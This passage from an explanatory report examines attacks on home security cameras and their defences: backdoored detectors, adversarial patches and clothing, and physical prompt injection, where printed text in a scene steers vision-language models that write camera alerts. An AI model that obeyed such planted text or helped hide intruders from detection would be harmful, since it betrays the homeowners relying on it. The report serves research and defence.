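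Everyday feedback could be more useful to an attacker if the customer also supplies the label, such as by marking an alert about a person as wrong. Some companies use customers' responses to improve the written descriptions of events. A few coordinated customers might be able to teach a shared person detector to ignore a particular shirt, but this is conjecture, and a maker could limit the risk by checking corrections before using them.

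A false entry in a system's list of familiar faces is also a conjectured risk, but it doesn't require any change to the model. A face recogniser typically turns each face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces the owner has named. If somebody stores a stranger's face under a relative's name, the system may identify the stranger as that relative, and an owner who has silenced alerts for relatives won't be alerted. Such an error affects only one household, and the owner can find it by looking through the list. It would also require a careless owner or somebody with access to the account. A person with deeper control of the camera wouldn't need a false entry, since he could change its thresholds and labels directly, as HiddenLayer's researchers did on their test camera.

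### Defences and where they fail

Most defences against backdoors come from work on classifiers. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) divides them into methods that detect a backdoored model or a triggered image and methods that repair the model by removing the suspect parts or retraining it. These methods don't carry over easily to object detectors, because an object detector produces many boxes for each image instead of one label and can fail in more ways.

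Checking the training pictures is the earliest chance to catch poisoned ones. *TransCAB* tested an existing tool for finding pictures whose content changes when software shrinks them. The version with the best balance of errors still accepted 38% of the poisoned pictures and rejected 18% of the clean ones. Some versions accepted every poisoned picture.

A maker can also examine the finished model. ODSCAN, a 2024 tool, searches for a small pattern that would make the detector misbehave, on the assumption that such a pattern is easier to find in a backdoored model. The search requires access to the model's internals, which a camera owner doesn't have. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that existing methods did not work well against backdoors in which one trigger affects every object in the scene. It proposes looking for unusual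 patterns in the detector's candidate boxes before the software removes duplicates.

Retraining on a few clean pictures takes little effort, but Dunnett and colleagues found it largely ineffective. With 50 or 100 clean pictures, chosen afresh in each of ten runs, their object-hiding backdoor still succeeded more than 40% of the time in most cases. That is well below its original rate, and a manufacturer with thousands of trusted pictures might do better. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead retrains the model on inputs crafted to provoke the suspected behaviour. It describes repair methods for detectors as scarce and identifies only one earlier method, which was specific to Faster R-CNN.

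Zeng and colleagues clean each picture before the detector sees it, without changing the model. Their program makes many damaged copies, for example by blurring the picture or adding noise, and repairs them with an image generator. It then runs the detector on all the copies and keeps the boxes that match across enough of them. The detector should still find a real person after most kinds of damage, but a trigger should stop working in many of the copies. Against a backdoor that changed labels on COCO, the method cut the attack's success rate to 1.5% and raised accuracy on the triggered pictures from 0.4% to 52.0%.

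The method needs to damage the picture in more than one way, because in a test with an object-hiding backdoor, the attack still succeeded 30% of the time after the picture was blurred and repaired. The method also relies on triggers being more fragile than natural objects. That is plausible for the chessboard pattern in this test, but a shop-bought shirt is a natural object, and the repair step might restore it along with its wearer. *FIGhost* (2025), which used fluorescent ink on traffic signs as a physical trigger, found the defences it tested ineffective.

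The extra computing would be a problem for a home camera too. If the cleaning program made 20 copies of each frame, the dedicated chip in the 2026 prototype with written alerts would need 1.7 to 3 seconds to check the copies, not counting the time to repair them.

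## Cameras that describe what they see in words

For years, camera alerts read "person detected" or just "motion detected". Several makers now pass the video to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, so the alert can describe what is happening. In some products, a model also determines whether the event is important enough to report to the owner. An intruder can therefore go unflagged even after the detector finds them, if the model wrongly treats the event as unimportant.

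### From a label to a sentence

As before, the camera starts recording after movement or a detection. Software then typically picks some frames from the clip and sends them to the model with a written request from the maker, such as to describe the main activity in one sentence. The model converts the frames and the request into a single series of numbers and writes its answer word by word, favouring words that fit the frames, the request and what it has already written. The owner sees no confidence score, so "A man is reading the gas meter" looks the same on the phone whether the frames were clear or dark and blurred.

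Wyze introduced these alerts in early 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Are Those Brake Lights or a House on Fire?*, and has since added a filter. Wyze says a second layer of AI examines both the video and the generated sentence, then scores the event's importance from 1, for routine activity such as a robot vacuum at work, to 5. Only events with high scores trigger a notification. A wrong sentence could mislead this second layer too, although it also has the video. *The Verge* reports in *Wyze's new camera filter claims to cut down on nuisance alerts* that recordings of all events stay in the app. If the filter gave a burglar a low score, the owner would have a recording but would not be notified.

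Ring sends Ring Pro subscribers a written description and a short animated preview when a camera recognises motion (BGR, *Your Ring Camera Has An AI Description Feature (And It's Pretty Creepy)*). It has also announced a feature that learns a home's regular activity and sends alerts only about departures from it (KnowTechie, *Ring's AI upgrades help cameras ignore the neighbor's cat*). That should remove many alerts about couriers, but the system might treat a burglar who looks like a courier as routine. Blink, Amazon's other camera brand, combines related alerts into one, and does so by default for subscribers who use its descriptions (Amazon, *Blink introduces Single Event Alert*).

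Google's cameras put short descriptions in notifications and write a daily summary. In November 2026, Sharma reported in *Google Home cameras are getting smarter with audio-aware alerts* that the descriptions can now mention sounds such as breaking glass. However, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, the camera captures and describes sound only after motion, a person, an animal, a package or a vehicle has triggered a recording. This limits the feature's use against burglars, because a window breaking out of view would not trigger a recording.

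Other companies are following. Apple announced descriptive alerts in June 2026 (Prospero, 2026, *Apple Intelligence security camera features just seriously undercut Ring and Google*). Arlo planned to release Threat Assessment in October. Morgan (2026), in *Arlo's new AI detection feature recognises break-ins and fires*, describes the feature as better detection of high-risk situations. AT&T sells Google's descriptions together with professional monitoring (Leon, *AT&T Brings Google Gemini Intelligence to Connected Life Security Cameras*), so an operator could step in if the owner misses an alert.

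### Bears, brake lights and a clown

In a May 2026 article carried by Hindustan Times, Wall Street Journal reporter Scott Calvert collected mistakes that these cameras had made without any attacker. A Wyze owner in Houston read an alert at work saying that her neighbour's house was on fire, but the camera had mistaken the brake lights of the neighbour's car for flames. A Ring customer on Long Island received a bear alert for a raccoon, and a Blink camera in Florida mistook a girl's reflection in a glass door for someone outside.

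Most of these mistakes are false alarms. For burglary, the more worrying mistakes are those in which the camera describes a person as something else. The Florida owner later received an alert about a brown bear in the yard after the camera filmed her sweeping in brown sportswear. This alert concerned her less than the one about the reflection. When a Blink customer in Maine stood on his porch in a horror-film clown mask, the alert accurately described a person standing there and looking around, but omitted the mask, which is the detail a homeowner would most want to know.

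Wyze's co-founder Dave Crosby replied that the descriptions are usually accurate and improve with user feedback, but that the models still have "billions of unique scenarios" to learn. A Ring spokesman said that descriptions may occasionally be imprecise and that the company uses customer feedback to refine its model. Neither reply included an error rate.

The anecdotes don't establish an error rate either. Wyze claims more than 13 million users, and more than 100 million Ring and Blink devices are active, though Ring did not disclose how many customers use AI. If a million cameras each sent one description a day and 0.1% were badly wrong, reporters would have 1,000 absurd alerts to choose from every day. Android Authority's *Gemini's camera AI thinks Aussie wildlife are people and cats are raccoons* describes an Australian owner whose Google cameras mistook kangaroos and wallabies for people.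 His report is evidence that the training pictures underrepresent Australia, but it doesn't show how often the cameras err.

### Measured error rates

*SmartHome-Bench* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study partly by Wyze staff, comes closest to measuring a rate. The researchers collected 1,203 home-camera clips from YouTube, and annotators marked each as normal, abnormal or too ambiguous to agree on. The researchers counted the 91 ambiguous clips as abnormal. They first asked several models simply whether each clip showed something abnormal. Later, they had the models condense a long list of household dangers into rules, use those rules to judge each clip, and then review their own answers.

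The shares of normal clips below follow from the precision and recall that the paper reports.

| Model and method | Abnormal clips flagged | Normal clips flagged by mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, simple question | 25.7% | 6% |
| GPT-4o, simple question | 55.2% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple question | 81.4% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, three steps | 76.7% | 19% |
| GPT-4o, three steps | 78.7% | 24% |
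| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three steps | 82.1% | 25% |

With the simple question, the models differ mostly in how readily they raise an alarm, like one detector set to different thresholds. The three-step procedure is a real improvement. It tripled the share of abnormal clips that Gemini flagged but also caused more false alarms, and it cut Claude's false alarms without losing any detections.

Whether a filter with these error rates would help depends on whether the owner reads a larger share of alerts when there are fewer of them. Suppose again that the owner looks at 60% of alerts in time. A filter that passes 82% of real intrusions would block alerts about the rest, but it would also cut routine notifications from fifteen a day to about four. If the owner then looked at more than 73% of alerts in time, they would see more intrusions than before (0.82 × 0.73 is about 0.60). If the filter performed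 as Gemini did on the simple question, even an owner who read every alert would see far fewer intrusions than without it.

These rates don't apply directly to cameras now sold. The models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better. "Abnormal" also covers falls, wildlife and a cat left alone outside, so 82% isn't the detection rate for burglars. YouTube clips also tend to be more dramatic than ordinary night-time footage of a back garden. A burglar may well look ambiguous until he forces the door, and the ambiguous clips were much harder. Claude with three steps flagged only 59% of them.

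Part of the difficulty is missing context. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a dog engaging with a person, who could be its owner playing with it or an intruder it is trying to drive off. A list of familiar faces might show which it is, though a better view of the same clip wouldn't.

### Whether to call the police

A model that judges urgency also needs to be consistent. Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested this with 928 videos that Ring customers had shared publicly in 2019. Annotators found an actual or attempted theft or break-in in 39.4% of them. The researchers gave three models up to ten frames from each video and asked, in separate requests, whether a crime was happening and whether somebody should call the police. They repeated each request three times.

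| Answer | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes, a crime is happening | 0.5% | 0% | 12% |
| Yes, call the police (all videos) | 20% | about 45% | about 45% |
| Yes, call the police (videos without a crime) | 11.9% | 38.5% | 43.0% |

GPT-4 refused to answer the police question about 80% of the time, and its percentages leave those refusals out.

The wording of the request therefore works like an alert threshold. A camera that alerted only when Gemini recognised a crime would have sent no alert for any theft or break-in in the set. With the police question, the same model would have flagged many of them, but also more than a third of the harmless visits. The camera's maker writes the request, and the owner normally never sees it.

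The models also based their answers on different things. GPT-4 was about 60 percentage points more likely to recommend calling the police for a home break-in than for somebody waiting at the door. For Claude, the difference was not significant. Gemini treated people who came to the entrance and left at once much like burglars. All three were far more likely to recommend calling the police at night, by 33 to 48 percentage points. Claude gave a different kind of answer from each of the other two models on most videos, although each model was fairly consistent when asked again about the same video.

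The models' recommendations also varied with the neighbourhood, although Jain and colleagues had not given them the videos' locations. Gemini recommended calling the police for 64.7% of crimes in majority-white areas and 51.8% elsewhere. But after the researchers controlled for the activity, the time of day and other factors, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police in whiter areas. The direction of any bias is hard to determine, but a burglary could go unflagged partly because of the neighbourhood it happened in.

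These results are more than two years old, and all three models now have much stronger successors. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey from February 2026, still uses GPT-4's answers from this study to illustrate the problem. No one appears to have published a repeat of the study with current models, so it is unclear whether they are more consistent.

### Writing in the scene

A person detector has no use for words on a sign. A vision-language model reads them, and this gives an attacker a new way to influence it. In simplified form, the model's answer is:

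answer = f(request, picture)

An attacker can't change the maker's request, but he can put text where the camera will see it. The model processes the request and the picture together, so it may treat that text as information about the scene, or even as part of its instructions. Using a misleading label to cause the first error is usually called a typographic attack, and using a printed instruction to cause the second is called physical prompt injection.

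*When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026) measured how misleading text affects models' answers about video. The researchers placed a wrong answer as visible text over video frames, then asked questions about the video. On one standard test, the text lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-235B, a large recent model, by 41.8 percentage points. Neither using larger models nor asking for step-by-step reasoning solved the problem. But the researchers added the text with software, so it was always sharp and faced the viewer.

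In *Devil in the Lens*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested printed instructions placed in real rooms. They took more than 200 photographs with Meta's smart glasses and gave the photographs to twelve models. The attacker knew the type of scene but not the wearer's question. The table gives average success rates for some of the models at four distances.

| Model | 1 m | 1.5 m | 2 m | 2.5 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
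| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.7% | 61.9% | 50.0% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.0% | 46.8% | 42.9% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.5% | 31.0% | 31.0% | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 23.8% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% | 19.0% | 0% | 0% |

Distance affected the attack's success more than dim light or a 45-degree viewing angle did, and the task also had a large effect. The task most like a security camera's job was judging whether the way ahead was safe. On that task, in good light within two metres, the attack succeeded every time against Qwen3-VL-235B, 88% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash and never against Gemini 3 Flash. On a task about describing people, however, it succeeded more often against the newer Gemini model (92%) than the older one (77%). Nearly all these percentages are multiples of 1/26, so each probably comes from only 26 trials.

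When software blurred text that looked like an instruction, the success rates fell to 15% or less in nearly every case. That is good evidence that the models were reacting to the words rather than to a sheet of paper blocking the view.

*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports even higher success rates, 80 to 98%, for a camera on a small ground vehicle that used six models from the 2024 generation. This count is generous because an attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's chosen word, so a model that merely mentioned what a sign said could count as fooled. The attacker also knew the name used to address the system, which a burglar might not know.

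The size of the text mattered a lot in their simulations. On a street, GPT-4o obeyed the text 84% of the time when the object carrying it filled 5% of the picture, but only 8% of the time at 3%. The other models obeyed it at most 4% of the time at the smaller size, though rates indoors were higher, up to 38%. With the 88-degree camera from the earlier example, a sheet of A4 paper one metre away fills about 3% of the picture. To fill 5% from three metres, a sign would need to be nearly a square metre. A visitor at a doorbell could manage this more easily than somebody crossing a garden. Newer models may read smaller text, so the attack will probably work from farther away.

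In a separate study called CHAI, researchers used misleading signs against robotic vehicles (Schneier on Security, *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs*, 2026). The signs also worked on a small robotic car in good and bad light (UC Santa Cruz, *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots*, 2026).

None of these experiments used a home camera. The nearest result on a home product is from August 2025, when researchers hid instructions in calendar invitations, not in camera images, and Google's Gemini carried them out on smart-home devices (Apostol (2025), in *Promptware Vulnerability Exposes Google Home Devices to Gemini AI Exploits*). A camera's describing model might be easier to attack than smart glasses because the maker's request is always the same, or harder because the maker can word that request to tell the model to ignore writing. A burglar holding up a sign would also be obvious to anyone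 who watched the clip.

### Richer context or false reassurance

Descriptions could make crude tricks less effective. Adversarial patches often failed on detectors designed differently from the ones they targeted, and a large vision-language model differs even more. It can also use the whole scene, including an open gate or a torch. HiddenLayer's researchers demonstrated their attack on a Wyze camera in August 2024 (SC Media, 2024), before Wyze introduced descriptions. A current model might well describe a man holding a picture of a dog, but this is an untested guess.

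The benefit also depends on what triggers the description. If any movement triggers it, the model may describe a person the detector missed. If the software sends the model only clips in which the detector found a person, a patch that hides someone from the detector also keeps the clip from reaching the model.

On the other hand, an owner who trusts the description has less reason to open the video. Amazon wants customers to tell urgent from everyday activity "with a quick glance at your phone", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Ring is using AI to generate video descriptions*. An owner who hears a noise at night may check the live video if the camera has sent nothing, but if it has just sent a description of a cat crossing the patio, she may assume the cat made the noise and go back to sleep.

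Models can give very specific descriptions that are wrong. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026), researchers changed each pixel of a cat video by at most 1/255 of its range, far too little to notice. Qwen3-VL then described a person cooking in a white chef's hat, down to the blue and white pattern on a bowl. This attack requires access to the video before the model receives it, so someone who is only standing in front of the camera couldn't carry it out. Specific details are also a problem when a model makes an ordinary mistake, because they make the wrong description more believable.

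Still, a wrong description at least notifies the owner that the camera saw something. With Ring's animated preview, she can see for herself that the "bear" is a person with a broom. Ring and Wyze could measure from their own apps how often people look at the preview when the description sounds harmless, but they have not published those figures.

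## Defences that act on the image and the model

A printed pattern works only if its pixels reach the detector and the detector's weights respond to them. Some defences therefore cover the pattern before the picture reaches the detector. Others retrain the detector on attacked pictures, or run it on many partly covered copies of each picture, at least one of which hides the pattern. These defences deal with patterns that a camera films, but they can't restore a jammed connection, and a trigger planted during training needs different remedies.

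Defences for object detectors long received less attention than defences for models that give a whole image one label. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists ten earlier surveys, only one of which covered object detectors. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 94 physical attacks and called for standard tests. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a standard test for patches.

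### Removing the patch

A removal defence marks the pixels that look suspicious, covers or smooths them, and passes the repaired picture to an ordinary detector. Filling the marked area with black usually works well enough. The hard part is finding the patch, and the methods go about it differently:

- LGS looks for areas where brightness changes abruptly from pixel to pixel, and smooths them.
- Jedi looks for areas with high entropy, a measure of how disordered the pixels are. Zmask looks for parts of the picture that cause unusually strong responses inside the detector.
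- SAC uses a network trained to outline patches. PAD uses a large general-purpose outlining model and looks for regions whose content doesn't fit their surroundings.
- Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard treat a patch as one more kind of object and draw a box around it.
- NutNet and DIFFender use models that have learned what ordinary pictures look like, and mark whatever doesn't fit.

These defences all assume that the patch differs measurably from ordinary clothing and that enough of the person remains visible for the model to detect them after the patch is removed.

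Zheng and colleagues tested these nine defences on 11 detectors. They made 94 patches with 13 attack methods and pasted them onto photographs to produce 94,000 pictures. The attacks had full access to the detectors but did not account for the defences. The table gives the average precision for detecting people, in percent, averaged over all the detectors, and the lowest value for each defence.

| Defence | Average | Lowest |
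| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30.7 | – |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 |
| Zmask | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |

The best three defences more than double the undefended result, but PAD needs about 30 seconds per picture, so it could hardly run on live video. SAC is the fastest, and NutNet is among the faster ones. NAPGuard outlines patches most accurately, but attacks succeed least often against NutNet. A defence can stop a patch from working without finding its exact edges, so its accuracy at outlining patches is a poor guide to whether a camera would report the person wearing one.

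Several of the methods learn from examples of patches and can fail badly on unfamiliar kinds. SAC reached an average precision of only 4.2% on the pattern that Wu and colleagues printed on posters and shirts. After Zheng and colleagues retrained it on their own collection, which did not contain that pattern, it reached 71.3%, while Ad-YOLO improved only from 18.3% to 22.4%. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) scores patch finders separately on patches they were trained on and patches they were not, and adds image noise to its tests. Makers should look at the score for unfamiliar patches, because a burglar can use a new one.

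Natural-looking patches, such as the dog pictures from 2021, are harder to remove but weaker. Without any defence, average precision was 73.5% with the dog-style patches, compared with 33.9% for the Leuven method. Against the dog-style patches, SAC made no difference, DIFFender lowered average precision by six points, and PAD raised it by about ten. Zheng and colleagues think natural-looking patches evade these defences because they differ statistically from other patches. They measured little difference in fine speckle, although researchers had assumed that natural-looking patches evade removal because they contain less of it.

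The methods find large patches more easily than small ones but recover fewer of the people behind them, presumably because blacking out a large patch also blacks out most of the body.

The same group printed 30 patches and photographed them with an iPhone at 3, 6 and 9 metres, from many angles and at five light levels. Most defences that worked on pasted patches also worked on printed ones. The defences did worst within 30 degrees of straight ahead, where the patches are strongest. They also did worse in dim light, which is a problem for cameras that need to detect burglars at night. PAD did worse than several other defences because it sometimes mistook the person for the patch and erased the person. The test produced 540 frames, an average of 18 per patch, which is too few to cover every combination of distance, angle and light.

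Most patch-removal methods have little effect on detection in pictures without a patch. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them with a Faster R-CNN detector that scored 96.2% on clean photographs of people. The detector still scored 96.2% with SAC, 96.1% with NAPGuard and 95.9% with LGS, but fell to 92.3% with Jedi and 90.0% with Ad-YOLO.

### How strong defences fell to adaptive attacks

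An adaptive attack is one whose designer knows the defence and optimises against it. For a removal defence, the attacker changes one thing in the usual calculation and looks for the patch P that minimises:

average over I and t of [highest person score after the defence has processed I with t(P) pasted on]

The program now favours patches that survive the removal step as well as fooling the detector. Against LGS, for example, adding a penalty for abrupt changes in brightness produces a smoother patch that LGS no longer marks.

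Li and colleagues attacked ten existing defences in this way, with Faster R-CNN as the detector. The table compares their results for the Leuven type of patch with the benchmark's results for the same kind of detector. All figures are average precision in percent.

| Defence | Benchmark, attacker ignores the defence | Adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.4 | 37.3 |
| NAPGuard | 85.8 | 47.0 |
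| LGS | 80.6 | 24.1 |
| Ad-YOLO | 72.8 | 39.0 |
| Jedi | 68.1 | 64.4 |
| SAC | 65.8 | 57.1 |

NAPGuard has the best benchmark result of these five defences, but against an attacker who knew about it, the detector scored less than ten points higher than with no defence. Under the same kind of attack, LGS made the detector perform worse than with no defence, possibly because smoothing also removes detail that the detector needs. The two defences that performed best against these informed attackers had the lowest scores in the benchmark.

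The columns are not a strict before-and-after comparison, because the benchmark averages many attacks, while Li and colleagues used one and were testing competitors of their own method. But the difference in protocol is unlikely to explain why the order almost reverses.

Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, and their explanation fits Jedi's result. They say a patch must be disordered to work, so an attacker who makes it orderly enough to escape Jedi also weakens it. They say the same of Zmask, since a patch that causes no strong responses inside the detector has little effect on it. The two groups disagree about SAC, probably because Zheng and colleagues, who found it easy to bypass, used a stronger attack.

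PAD also held up in the benchmark's adaptive test, and DIFFender did better than NutNet. PAD held up because it contains a large model that makes the attacker's calculation difficult, and DIFFender did better because it behaves partly at random, so the attacker gets a different result each time. Neither obstacle rules out an effective patch. An attacker could average over many random runs, or use a search that needs only the detector's scores, as Niu and colleagues did for their night-time clothing.

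Full-body clothing defeated all these defences. Li and colleagues dressed simulated people in adaptive versions of two existing garments, one with a repeating texture from 2022 and one with camouflage from 2023. None of the ten defences kept average precision above 6% on either garment. In the benchmark, NAPGuard had reached 68.2% and NutNet 80.2% against the same type of texture, but there it was pasted on as a patch. If a defence removes a shirt and trousers from the image, the detector has little more than a head and hands left to recognise.

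### Training the detector on attacked pictures

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the detector's average error small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make this quantity small:

average over pictures of [largest error an attacker can cause within set limits]

The part in brackets is an attack on the current detector, so the program has to attack and retrain in turn, which can multiply the cost. Pictures with several people make it worse, because each of them may carry a patch. *PBCAT* describes a cheaper procedure:

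1. For about half of the objects in a training picture, the program picks a square at a random position near the middle of the object. With a fixed position, the detector could learn to use the patch as a clue to where the object is.
2. It divides the square into 64 small ones and keeps the half in which changes affect the detector's error most.
3. It changes the brightness of these by up to a quarter of the full range. It also changes every pixel in the whole picture by up to 1.6%, too little to notice.
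4. It adjusts the detector's weights to give the right boxes anyway, and reuses the same calculation to strengthen the attack for the next step.

Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, against 34 hours for an earlier method that uses only the faint changes. The trained detector runs as fast as before. The table gives its average precision for people, in percent, under adaptive attacks.

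| Training or defence | Clean photographs | Leuven patch | Repeating texture | Camouflage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Best result without adversarial training | – | 64.4 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| Faint changes only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Retraining lowers the detector's score on clean photographs by less than one point. On clean simulated people, the retrained detector scored 92.5%, compared with 86.4% for the ordinary one. Retraining is the only approach here that recovers more than half of the detection performance lost to the two garments, though the detector still misses many wearers.

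When Li and colleagues trained a detector with square patches alone, its average precision against the Leuven patch was 35.4%, slightly below the result of ordinary training. Adding the faint changes to the whole picture raised it to 72.8%. Training with larger patches did not help against adversarial clothing and could make the detector worse, perhaps because they hide too much of the person for it to learn from.

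The gains also vary between detectors. On FCOS, the method raised average precision against the Leuven patch only from 53.9% to 58.0%, although it helped much more against the texture. On the transformer-based DN-DETR, average precision reached 56.8% against the camouflage but just 16.8% against the texture. Li and colleagues left out the YOLO family because their method starts from an adversarially trained network, and none was available for YOLO. This gap matters for homes because small YOLO models suit cheap hardware.

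The garment results come from pictures of simulated people against 130 backgrounds. The group also ran the detector on four videos of people wearing real adversarial clothing. It detected the people in most frames, while the ordinary detector often missed them, but the paper gives no counts. The clothes came from the earlier studies, so this was not an adaptive attack.

A burglar would probably also have a pattern made for some other model. In software tests, a retrained Faster R-CNN scored 90.9% and 86.3% against two kinds of patch made for an ordinary one, up from 31.7% and 54.4% without the defence. Patches made against one retrained detector and tried on another were more effective, lowering scores to between 60% and 83%. The defence is therefore weaker against an attacker who expects it and develops patches on a retrained model.

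### Several rounds of attack and retraining

In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) fill part of the gap for YOLO. Over repeated rounds, they optimised new patches against the current version of YOLOv10, then retrained it with those patches pasted onto a quarter of the people in the training pictures. They kept the share low because a detector trained on too many patched people may learn to treat patches as part of a person, which in a home could cause a false alarm over a patterned cushion.

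The detector's accuracy on clean pictures stayed between 0.58 and 0.59 through all five rounds, on a stricter version of average precision that also measures how well the boxes fit. Plain grey squares lowered it to 0.52. When the researchers retrained with only the newest patch, optimised patches lowered it by a further 0.10 on average and 0.16 at most. Only about half of the people in the test pictures carried a patch, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger.

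Detectors trained only on the newest patches also became weaker against older ones. Keeping all the earlier patches in the training set solved this, and using three new patches per round instead of one also helped. *IPG* (2025) proposes a faster way to produce varied patches for this kind of training and reports that it makes models more robust.

But later patches were also stronger and worked better on other YOLO detectors. Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough, but they never trained their detectors with the faint changes that made such a difference in *PBCAT*. The two studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both show that training on patches alone gives limited protection.

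### Covering half the picture at a time

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the result, so an adaptive attacker gains nothing as long as he stays within them. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, developed such a defence for detectors:

1. The program divides the picture with 30 evenly spaced vertical lines and 30 horizontal ones. For each line, it makes two copies, each with one side blacked out, for a total of 120 copies.
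2. It runs an ordinary detector on the original picture and on every copy.
3. It discards any box from a copy if a box with the same label in the original picture covers more than 60% of it. It merges the boxes that remain and adds them to those from the original.

Suppose an intruder has a patch on his chest. The copy that hides everything below his shoulders hides the whole patch, so the attacker can't influence the detector's output on that copy. If the detector can recognise a person from the head and shoulders, it will draw a box around him. The defence doesn't require knowing where the patch is, because some line will separate the patch from part of the body.

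An attacker might still try to get this box thrown away in step 3 by provoking a misleading box in the original picture. The proof shows why that fails. Say the intruder's true outline box has an area of 100, and the box from the copy has an area of 30, with 3 of that outside the true box. To remove it, another "person" box would have to cover more than 60% of it, or 18. At most 3 of those 18 can lie outside the true box, so the replacement covers more than 15% of the intruder. Either way, the system reports a person there. In general, the guaranteed share is:

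(0.6 × area of the copy's box − its area outside the true box) / area of the true box

Xiang and colleagues count an object as certified if this share is above zero for every possible position of the patch. They measured certified recall, the fraction of objects in the test pictures that are certified, for a square patch covering 1% of the picture. VOC, like COCO, is a standard set of photographs of many kinds of objects, not just people.

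| Position of the patch | YOLOR on VOC | Swin on VOC | YOLOR on COCO | Swin on COCO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 34.9% |
| Close to it | 46.7% | 55.2% | 28.8% | 24.8% |
| On the object | 18.0% | 22.5% | 15.5% | 11.7% |

The detectors were set to find 80% of the objects on VOC and 60% on COCO without any attack, so these are the highest values possible in the table. On clean pictures, the defence lowered average precision by about one point. Only the last row is relevant to a worn patch, and its values are low.

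### What the certificate leaves out

A certified recall of 18% means that the proof fails for the other 82%, not that attacks succeed against them. A real printed patch is also much more limited than the proof assumes. In the 2025 benchmark, a strong patch reduced YOLOv3 to 32.2%, and *ObjectSeeker* brought it back to 69.2%. NutNet and PAD reached about 87% in the same test, but they offer no guarantee against future attacks.

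The certificate also applies only to test images in which someone has already labelled the objects. On a live camera, the defence does not indicate whether the person now in the garden is a certified case.

The certificate covers patches of up to 1% of the picture, but a person in home footage may fill little more than that. With the 88-degree camera from the earlier example, someone 1.7 metres tall and half a metre wide fills about 4.5% of the picture at three metres and 1.1% at six. At six metres, a patch of the certified size could cover nearly the whole person, and then no detector could find him. A real 40-centimetre plate would fill only about 0.2% at that distance, so a certificate for smaller patches would be more useful for a garden camera. At a doorbell, the same plate would exceed the 1% limit.

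The proof assumes there is only one patch. To handle two, the researchers covered the picture with every pair of masks from a set of 40, which takes about 800 masked copies of the picture. With two patches of 0.5% each, certified recall for patches on the object fell to 5.1%. They tested this on 200 pictures and checked only a sample of the possible patch positions.

Any mask that removes a patterned shirt and trousers from the image leaves the detector only a bare head or hands to recognise. The Wyze camera that HiddenLayer examined did not detect a person from a face alone.

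The defence guarantees only that the box will overlap the person. In principle that is enough for an alert, but a filter may still discard the box. Frigate's masks, for example, go by the bottom centre of the box, and a box around the head alone ends much higher in the picture than one that reaches the feet.

Some newer certificates cover simpler models. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) applies to models that list everything in a picture without drawing boxes, which might suit small home devices that only report whether a person is present. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that guarantees the system will notice a harmful patch, rather than guaranteeing the right answer. It can certify some pictures that earlier methods of this kind could not because the model had mislabelled them or their masked copies led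 to different labels.

The computing time is manageable for a home system if it checks only some frames. On the dedicated chip in the 2026 prototype with written alerts, 121 runs would take 10 to 18 seconds, which is too slow to check every frame. Checking one frame from each of 200 clips a day would take about an hour of computing at most, and an alert 18 seconds late could still arrive during the burglary. Choosing the frame would be harder, because it must show the intruder clearly and the detector has not found him. Xiang and colleagues also suggest checking only some frames, and report that eight graphics cards and other improvements cut the time per picture to 40 milliseconds. A battery-powered camera would have to leave the work to a recorder or a server.

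### Two false warnings a day

Some defences warn about a suspected patch instead of repairing the picture. For a home, the rate of false warnings matters more than anything in the tables above. Suppose a camera records 200 clips a day, and the patch alarm fires wrongly on 1% of clean clips. The owner gets two false warnings a day, or 730 a year. If someone with a patch came to the house once in a hundred years, there would be 73,000 false warnings for each real one, so the owner would soon switch the feature off.

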